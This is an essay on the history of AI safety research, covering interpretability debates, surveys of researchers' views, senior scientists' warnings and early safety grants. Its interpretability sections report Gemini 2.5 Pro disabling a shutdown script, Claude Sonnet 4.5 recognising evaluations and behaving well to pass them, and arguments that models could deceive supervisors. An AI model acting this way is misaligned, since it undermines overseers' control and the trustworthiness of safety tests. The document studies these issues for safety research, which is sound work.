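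Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that July and later made it indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burned out and less sure that authors needed a journal when they could publish their own work. Several Circuits researchers had meanwhile moved to Anthropic, where they published the Transformer Circuits thread themselves and turned from image models to language models. The induction head paper is part of that thread.

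Conference papers followed, including one at ICLR in 2023 on how a small language model predicts "Mary" after text like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". But Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, still found the most accessible introductions scattered across blogs and lists. ICML hosted the field's first academic workshop that summer, and the announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. Over 600 people attended the second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

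Reviewers' approval seems to have been a "lagging indicator", since it came after the field had attracted people and money. This suggests that peer review isn't the only way to gain standing. But Olah and his colleagues benefited from the names of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a student who put equally good work on a personal website could hardly have expected the same attention. Researchers have also kept using academic venues as the field has grown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has authors from AI companies, safety institutes and universities, appeared as a preprint in January and in the peer-reviewed journal TMLR in September.

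### Two communities studying the same models

Language researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. They had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both worked in this tradition, explain that the Circuits approach was new to computer vision. When its practitioners turned to language in 2021, they entered a field where others already had similar aims and methods.

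Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk that understanding the models better could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication, in case it helped make AI more capable. Many of the established researchers didn't know that this second community existed.

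The complaints about rediscovered methods came when the newcomers began to appear at conferences. Jacob Andreas, an established researcher, joked on Twitter that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again." A probe is a simple classifier used to read a fact, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Language researchers had already learned that a badly designed probe can appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and anyone who didn't know their papers risked making the same mistake. In his popular guide to the field, Nanda credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which tests causes by copying activity from one run of a model into another. But other researchers had applied the method to neural networks in 2020.

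Saphra and Wiegreffe gathered these complaints from social media, so the complaints don't show how much work the newcomers duplicated. One of the sharpest was that a paper Hendrycks had worked on ignored about five years of research. He regularly published at mainstream conferences, so publishing there evidently doesn't guarantee that authors know the literature of a neighbouring field.

Established interpretability researchers increasingly adopted the "mechanistic" label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to students needing advisers and funders needing people to give grants to. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars to the subject. In this case, safety researchers brought money and popularity to an established field rather than gaining respect from it. Researchers could adopt the label without fearing human extinction, though, and Saphra and Wiegreffe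 expected many to continue out of curiosity and social responsibility even if the alignment community lost interest.

### Olah's and Nanda's reasons

Olah compared AI development to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when somebody skips the analysis. Interpretability might similarly make machine learning researchers uncomfortable with systems that nobody understands.

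Neel Nanda quoted this analogy in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a few hours while working at Anthropic. He collected 19 arguments for interpretability research, several from an account of Olah's views. The most direct was that developers could inspect a trained model and release it only if they were confident it was safe. A deceptive model's internal activity might reveal the deception even if the model passed every test.

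Some of the other arguments depended on influencing people. Nanda thought that a real example of a model with a hidden goal would make it easier to convince sceptics and might bring more people into the work. It could also persuade companies to slow down. A sceptic would learn something about the danger itself from such an example, which they would not from a respected paper on induction heads. Nanda also listed two changes in the culture of machine learning, including the one in Olah's analogy. A small discussion group that rated the arguments put both in the bottom third and ranked speeding up other alignment research first. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

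### Segerie on deception and recruitment

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagreed with most of Nanda's list. He taught newcomers to AI safety and thought he had steered too many of them into interpretability.

Segerie doubted that anyone could certify a model as safe by inspecting its parts. A part that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking, depend on many parts working together. Deception might also leave nothing to find. Segerie quoted Hubinger's argument that a model could behave well under supervision because this is a good way to gain influence, without yet having a plan to betray anyone, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

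Segerie also thought the explanations covered very little of the systems. The study of Mary and John covered only how GPT-2 Small, already an old and weak model, chose one word, and he reckoned that understanding the study fully would take a three-hour video. He expected that if DeepMind ever found a deceptive model, its researchers would do so mainly by prompting the model and reading its answers.

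The best argument Segerie could find for interpretability was outreach. He called it a "honeypot for junior researchers" and thought most of the people it attracted should then work on something else. Of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a 2023 training programme, 14 were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other safety hackathons by the same organiser. Segerie also quoted a post about the closure of the Lightcone offices, a workspace for the safety community. Giving an insider's impression, the post directly criticised the credibility strategy, claiming that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit".

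In terms of the break-even calculation, Segerie thought interpretability brought in many recruits but that *q*, the relevant share of their work, was low. His figures suggest it may have brought in fewer counterfactual recruits than he supposed. The students at ARENA had already chosen a programme in AI safety, so interpretability probably changed what they worked on more than whether they worked on safety at all. The same is probably true of the newcomers in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history who came because they already feared extinction. Hackathons may have reached more newcomers, but attending one for a weekend takes much less commitment than a career in safety.

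In a comment under the essay, Ngo called this the wrong way to reason about new science because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. That is true of some breakthroughs, but the argument gives funders no way to choose between interpretability and any other promising subject, including agent foundations. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies more usefully that a critic as sweeping as Segerie has to show that the research would fail to help in the vast majority of plausible futures, not just in some.

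### Hendrycks on complex systems

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain them, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often where a system is dangerous.

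Hendrycks and Hiscott listed disappointments in interpretability research. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the field should get fewer resources. Only a month earlier, Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, had called for more resources and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

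The article counts saliency maps among the failures, but these were other researchers' work, and Olah had coined the term "mechanistic" to distinguish his own work from them. Hendrycks also had his own alternative to promote, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. Still, the Chinchilla result is fair evidence that methods developed on small models become laborious and incomplete on large ones.

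### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind and led its interpretability team, had come to share some of these doubts. The summary of his September 2025 interview with Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Late that year, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for making AGI safe and use whatever method worked.

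The team's main lesson came from sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. These are meant to deal with superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder takes a list *x* of a network's internal activity and describes it with a longer list of features *f*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, the basic method trains the autoencoder to make this sum small:

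‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the features *f*)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hoped that each feature would then represent one concept, such as a particular city or a tone of flattery.

Nanda's team improved the autoencoders so that they reconstructed a model's activity more accurately with the same number of features. In hindsight, the team couldn't say how a smaller error helped anyone who wanted a safe model. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that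 researchers had hidden in a model, but the team decided that this did not justify the field's effort on them.

It now recommends that every project be tested on a "proxy task", a task on today's models where success would give researchers good reason to think they had made progress towards a safety goal. It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or shutting down came first. When they made the priority clear in the prompt, the model always complied. They solved the problem without looking inside the network, as Segerie would have predicted.

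One commenter on the post objected that people who demand a practical payoff within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about the change, and wrote that he had left interpretability out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" because he was already sceptical of it then. He blamed its long dominance partly on "genius worship" of Olah.

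*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on every task will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It also criticizes tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English, because the program that writes the description can describe thoughts the model never had.

### A safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5

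Nanda's team used an example from Anthropic to show that interpretability can already help in a real safety assessment. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. To make one, researchers give a model two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and subtract the model's internal activity on the second from its activity on the first. The difference is a list of numbers *v* that roughly represents the idea "this is a test". They run the model again and replace its activity *x* with *x* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. With this idea suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved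 in about 8 percent of cases.

The 8 percent isn't a reliable measure of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Nanda's team acknowledged it is hard to tell whether such a change removes awareness of the test or has some other effect. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours Anthropic was looking for. The experiment still gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0 percent, which is important to know before releasing a model.

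This is the best evidence against Segerie's view that anything useful would come from other methods, although he had questioned whether steering vectors should count as interpretability. Steering vectors are also closer to Hendrycks's approach than to the Circuits thread. After years of work, sparse autoencoders did no better here than a vector made from a single pair of prompts.

### How interpretability differs from robustness

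Research on sparse autoencoders drifted from its purpose much as research on small adversarial changes to images did, as researchers improved a metric without knowing what it meant for safety. Much of the autoencoder work first appeared on forums and company websites, so avoiding conferences did not prevent the drift.

Robustness researchers continued to compete on small changes for years after Gilmer and his colleagues criticised the practice, whereas Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back on autoencoders in March 2025, after little more than a year. The team had a purpose to judge its results by, and its employer paid salaries whether or not referees liked those results. A doctoral student who needed two more papers to graduate might have kept improving the autoencoders. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's advice that people who share the original worry should stay involved in a field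 as it grows. In interpretability, however, those people had also helped create the enthusiasm that Hendrycks complained about.

An explanation of a network is harder to refute than the published defences that Carlini broke. Several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Two papers from 2026 try to set better standards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues including Saphra and Wiegreffe, proposes judging findings by whether they help somebody make a concrete decision outside interpretability research. Barez, Wu and colleagues wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey with Bengio among its senior advisers. They offer a common way to evaluate claims about mechanisms, but consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with failures, such as deception, that tests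 of behaviour miss.

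## What changed researchers' minds: papers, senior endorsement or the models themselves

Robustness and interpretability became respectable subjects, but a researcher can respect them without believing that AI might end humanity. Many more machine learning researchers express that belief publicly now than in 2015. They may have been influenced more by famous scientists announcing that they were frightened than by the safety papers that supporters of the credibility strategy would like to credit. Or they may have watched language models improve and drawn their own conclusions.

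### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compare them with the first, from 2016. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now, and offered five answers from "much less" to "much more". They told respondents to count research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, and to leave out any reduction in risk that comes from making the systems more capable.

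The newest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but date from December 2024. The response rate and percentage in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 49% |
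| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

Most respondents saw only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than the table suggests: 167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If *p* is the share who wanted more priority and *n* the number who answered, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two surveys is about

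1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The rise of 19 points (±9) between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be due to chance, but the rise of 2 points (±6) between 2022 and 2023 may only be chance.

Most of the growth in support for safety research had already happened when the 2022 survey closed on August 3, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT nor the well-known warnings of 2023 can explain it. The growth may even have come before GPT-3, which appeared in 2020. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) drew on a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at the top machine learning conferences, a strong majority of whom thought AI safety research should be prioritised. If the 2019 and 2022 answers are comparable, researchers came to support safety research while language models were still unimpressive and "Concrete Problems in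 AI Safety" was fairly new.

This is the best survey evidence for the influence of papers, but it doesn't show that they caused the change. Much else happened between 2016 and 2019, including DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and a series of scandals about biased software. Many respondents probably had harms other than extinction in mind when they asked for more safety research. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83 percent thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

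Low response rates could distort all these figures. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. Grace replied to this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, pointing out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

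That is a good answer to anyone who thinks activists filled in the survey. It is less useful for judging the trend, because the response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, and a change in who replied could easily produce a two-point rise.

### What 28 researchers thought of safety writing

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out which writing about AI safety was compelling to machine learning researchers. They chose authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and gave them eight fairly short introductions, some of them essays or blog posts and others talks to watch or read. About 28 people went through all eight in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

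Steinhardt's series of blog posts, "More Is Different for AI", ranked first on all three scales. In the combined ranking, next came a talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the future and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, followed by pieces by Schulman and Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard did worse, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI did worst, though people in the effective altruism movement tended to admire both. The participants had much the same complaints as ICML's reviewers had about Ngo's paper. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, with more evidence and less philosophy, and several disliked the emphasis on existential risk.

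Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for people in their own field. Their results can't show whether the author or the style mattered more, because the machine learning researchers mostly wrote in the style of their field. But who wrote a piece can't be the whole explanation. Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet participants liked his talk less than Bowman's essay. Russell was by far the most eminent of the eight and finished in the middle. Gates's talk came second, but participants may have been polite about it because Gates was one of the people running the study.

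With 28 readers, small differences between the pieces mean little. More seriously, Gates and Burns measured approval, not whether anyone became more worried. One commenter on the results noticed that the popular pieces tended to be less direct about existential risk. Readers may like an essay because they can agree with it without changing their minds about anything important.

None of the eight was a conference paper, either, so the study tested ways of explaining the danger rather than the credibility strategy, which depends on colleagues seeing respectable papers accumulate over several years. There is little evidence about that strategy beyond Krueger's memory. He credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy around 2016. Afterwards, when he told strangers at conferences that he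 was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would politely call that cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they would rather not hear about. If his experience was typical, the papers had made the subject acceptable without making people curious about the danger.

Many researchers still don't know the arguments about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources. Even if everyone who knew the term agreed, at least 57 percent of the experts agreed without having heard of it. Most of the concerned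 experts can't have become concerned by reading much of the safety literature, which uses the term constantly.

In one survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, as advocates of more safety papers would hope. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and a single survey can't show which came first.

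### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Russell was warning the field in public by 2013, when he spoke on a panel at IJCAI, a long-established AI conference. In April 2014 he wrote a newspaper article on the dangers of AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Krueger thought a warning from someone of Russell's standing should have ended the claim that no serious person was worried. Instead, the deep learning researchers Krueger knew dismissed Russell as "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"), a term for the approaches that came before machine learning.

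Journalists wanted to hear from the leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and all three played down the danger. Krueger thinks this was because their methods had been unfashionable for years and were just beginning to succeed, so it was a bad moment to ask whether success might be a problem. Bengio soon came to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably study it, though he thought there were more pressing problems.

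In 2023 Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds. Hinton left Google that May and told interviewers he no longer believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published the statement that Krueger had initiated. Its one sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

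The reception had changed quickly. Earlier that spring, Krueger's magazine comment *Facing ai extinction* described how the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to fear that AI would kill everyone. When a reporter raised the subject again after the statement, nobody laughed, according to the newsletter *ai 14 a very good sentence*.

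Machine learning researchers may have listened to Hinton and Bengio partly because of when they spoke, and not only because of their standing in the field. Russell's message had hardly changed over the previous decade. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that for a decade his research had focused on how people can keep power over machines more powerful than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). But Hinton and Bengio spoke when anyone with a browser could talk to ChatGPT, while in 2013 the most impressive neural networks labelled photographs. Colleagues might have ignored Hinton too if he had said the same thing ten years earlier.

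The surveys suggest that there were obstacles besides Russell's reputation. Grace and colleagues showed respondents a summary of his argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and the problem was rated more important than in 2016. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Ng's objection about timing therefore persisted after much of the disagreement about whether the problem was real had faded.

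The survey of October 2023 showed no sign that that year's endorsements had frightened ordinary researchers. The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Over the same period, the expected date of machines that could outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress of language models, but it had not led them to expect more dangerous machines. AI Impacts had added four venues to its invitation list by then, though researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

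In the 2024 survey, answers to a separate question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment changed only slightly, although Portfolio reports that the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent in a year. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47 percent of those asked this question already gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and the following year 51 percent did so across three similar versions of the question. The mean for the original version rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

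The endorsements may have changed what researchers would say more than what they believed. Their median estimate of the chance of disaster was already 5 percent in 2016, a substantial chance, when few of them would have raised the subject at a conference. Someone who privately gave extinction a 5 percent chance could discuss it more comfortably after Hinton had done so. This fits Krueger's memory of a taboo, and it would explain how public concern could rise so fast in 2023 while anonymous answers barely changed.

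Signatures are also poor evidence of why people worry. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the statement and had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he still considered the risk worth worrying about, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can affect many of them at once. But he added, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, remained a sceptic, so researchers who wanted to follow an eminent scientist had to choose between them.

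### What language models changed

Krueger thinks the field became interested in alignment mainly because it made language models such as GPT-3 more useful, rather than out of curiosity or fear of extinction. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger says he had this conversation half a dozen times at every conference. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning, when students recognized the subject's promise before their supervisors did.

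The professors stopped resisting AI safety, but Krueger had mixed feelings about its success because he thought the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy. Those methods relied on a model's learned estimate of what people want, and he had insisted on stating the limits of that approach in a research agenda he helped write.

Papers by safety researchers still deserve some credit for the field's interest in alignment. Christiano and Amodei had helped develop a method of learning from human judgements, which was ready when companies needed to make language models follow instructions. Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped that researchers would keep tested ideas available for a crisis, but companies found this one useful for a product. The episode shows that a safety paper can matter a great deal to people who don't share the researchers' motive, but not that those people come to share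 it.

Krueger says that senior professors came to him later, in 2021 and especially 2022, with worries about extinction. Much of this happened before ChatGPT, when researchers were already using large models that the public had hardly heard of. Famous colleagues had not yet spoken out, so if Krueger's dates are right, the models are the more likely cause of the professors' worries.

Krueger is not neutral, though. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His explanation has also shifted. In the 2023 comment he blamed culture and history for researchers' lack of concern. He said that after several waves of excitement came to nothing, researchers stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. When outsiders asked, researchers dismissed the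 question as science fiction without knowing the arguments. If ignorance was the main problem, clear writing should have helped. The two explanations are compatible, because researchers might ignore an argument until they see a machine that makes it worth learning.

Hinton's and Bengio's own reasons fit such a combination. Hinton had revised his estimate of how soon machines would surpass people, and in interviews he gave technical reasons, including that many copies of a program can share what each has learned. Bengio similarly wrote that many experts agreed superhuman abilities might arrive in a few years, and that digital machines have advantages over biological ones. He also argued that people should take catastrophe seriously even if its probability is small, because it would be so bad, and that an AI without a body could do immense harm if it could manipulate or pay people to act for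 it.

Only the first of Bengio's points depends much on recent progress, and even there he relied partly on what other experts thought. The rest resemble arguments that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had been making for years, but they now seemed to Bengio to apply within his lifetime. Neither he nor Hinton said that a robustness benchmark or a result about neural circuits had persuaded him.

Less famous researchers reasoned similarly. In September 2023, Sohl-Dickstein listed his greatest fears in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, beginning with targeted manipulation of people and ending with the loss of human control. He had helped invent diffusion models, which many image generators use, and he expected AI to do far more good than harm. He opened his argument with what AI had recently learned to do, such as writing software and passing the bar exam, and said he was not the first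 to have any of these thoughts.

### How researchers could separate the causes

Gates and Burns could test some of this by repeating their study with several hundred conference authors, giving them all the same essay but attributing it to Hinton for half of them and to an unknown philosopher for the other half. Any difference in the effect would come from the name. Other groups could read a well-regarded safety paper or watch a current model deceive the person testing it. All participants would estimate the chance of extinction beforehand and again six months later, since a brief change of opinion would matter little.

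*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) partly follows such a design, because it surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event about the risk. But the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already 50.5 percent before the event, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. To avoid starting with such an audience, organisers would need to recruit people who had no wish to attend.

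A survey could also follow the same researchers for several years. AI Impacts invites whoever has published recently, and machine learning grew so fast that many of the people who answered in 2022 would still have been students or in other jobs in 2016. If newcomers cared more about safety research than the people already in the field, support for it could have risen without anyone changing their mind. Grace and her colleagues found that in 2023, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. That is evidence against the idea that the fear of extinction came from young researchers entering the field, but it doesn't settle why support for safety research grew.

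Comparing subfields would also help. If language models changed people's minds, researchers who worked with them should have become worried in 2020 or 2021, before colleagues in robotics or learning theory. If the endorsements changed people's minds, opinion should have shifted in almost every subfield in the spring of 2023. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of computational linguists thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows that many language researchers were worried before ChatGPT, but nobody asked the rest of the field the same question that year. The AI Impacts surveys can't provide the comparison either, because none was run between 2016 and 2022, when most of the rise in support for safety research took place.

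Even good data would not fully settle how much credit belongs to the papers, the endorsements and the models. If a student began to worry because Hinton did, and Hinton began to worry because of what he saw language models do, both the endorsement and the models were necessary. Earlier papers may also have contributed, because a famous scientist risks less by endorsing a worry that already has workshops, technical terms and respectable colleagues behind it. He can also point his students to problems they can work on.

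There is some evidence that papers prepared the ground in this way. Bengio's group had accepted money for safety research in 2017, six years before he publicly warned about AI's dangers. Hendrycks had a strong publication record when his organisation asked eminent scientists to sign the statement. *Managing AI Risks*, published in October 2023, listed Krueger alongside senior figures such as Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley. *Science* published a later version in 2024, with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Mindermann among its authors. Mindermann had worked with Ngo on the paper that ICML rejected. By then, senior researchers were giving their endorsement in a paper that younger safety researchers had helped to write.

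None of this shows that Hinton and Bengio would have stayed silent otherwise. In March 2023, Bengio and Russell had already signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with no comparable record in machine learning.

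## What the strategy built by 2023: grants, workshops, students and professors

The Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures from eminent people in January 2015. That month it held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" and published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Supporters of the credibility strategy expected this kind of recognition to bring in grants, then students, and eventually professors. By 2023 AI safety had all three, but it is hard to say how many of the students and professors would have worked on it anyway.

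### The 2015 conference, letter and grants

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind among the letter's signatories. Musk said he was donating $10 million because he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The strategy assumes that standing attracts money, and here it did so very quickly, even though GiveWell couldn't tell how much of the letter's worry the signatories shared. But they had earned their standing in ordinary AI research, so the episode doesn't show that safety papers create it.

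In July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million. Musk's donation could supply at most $6 million in that round, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that good proposals would not be rejected. Most of Musk's money was for technical research, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2015). Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans each led a project on how AI systems could learn what people value. Other teams studied the economic effects of AI or human control over weapons.

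Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the Terminator films distracted people from the real issues. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) still described the programme as a way to stop AI from "going down Skynet's path", a reference to the murderous computer network in those films.

These grants were the first big effort to interest mainstream researchers in AI safety. The average award was under $200,000, and the institute had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long applications were partly to blame, and that this might also explain why few of the winning projects involved deep learning, which was about to take over the field.

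Some of the recipients were leading figures in mainstream AI. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI. Dietterich's project concerned systems that detect when they are failing to cope with a new situation. He had described similar work to GiveWell in 2014, so the grant probably let him do more of the work he already wanted to do.

Five years later, Russell, at Berkeley, and Christiano, at OpenAI, were still working on safety, but both had been worried about AI before they received the grants. Christiano left OpenAI around the beginning of 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who had received a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, had gone to run AI research at JPMorgan Chase.

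Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of all 37 teams. Open Philanthropy planned to keep track of their papers and conference talks. It did not expect to judge with confidence how well the projects were going, because it hoped for long-term benefits to the field. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

### Russell's centre and Bengio's laboratory

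Open Philanthropy (2016) gave the Berkeley centre $5.6 million over five years, hoping that a well-funded centre at a major university would give AI safety a lasting place in mainstream AI research. It also valued Russell's "good reputation throughout the field". Seven other professors joined him as co-investigators or collaborators, including Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley and Bart Selman at Cornell. The foundation forecast a 50 percent chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

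The centre probably depended on the grant. Russell did not plan to announce it without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and the 2021 renewal was more than twice the original grant. In the 1990s Russell had already tried to interest his colleagues in the long-term effects of AI, so he was not a recruit. Anyone who took up AI safety only because of the strategy would have to be among the students and the other professors.

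In Montreal, Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million to Bengio and his colleagues, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. It considered Bengio "one of the best positioned to help build the talent pipeline", because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or companies. The foundation gave Bengio the full amount he said he could productively use for safety research, $400,000 a year.

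Open Philanthropy expected the grant to be worthwhile even if Bengio followed his research plan exactly, though some of its advisers had reservations about the plan. It was evidently paying for his influence as well as for particular results. But it said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it found unpromising. It gave the institute a separate $2 million over two years for safety research.

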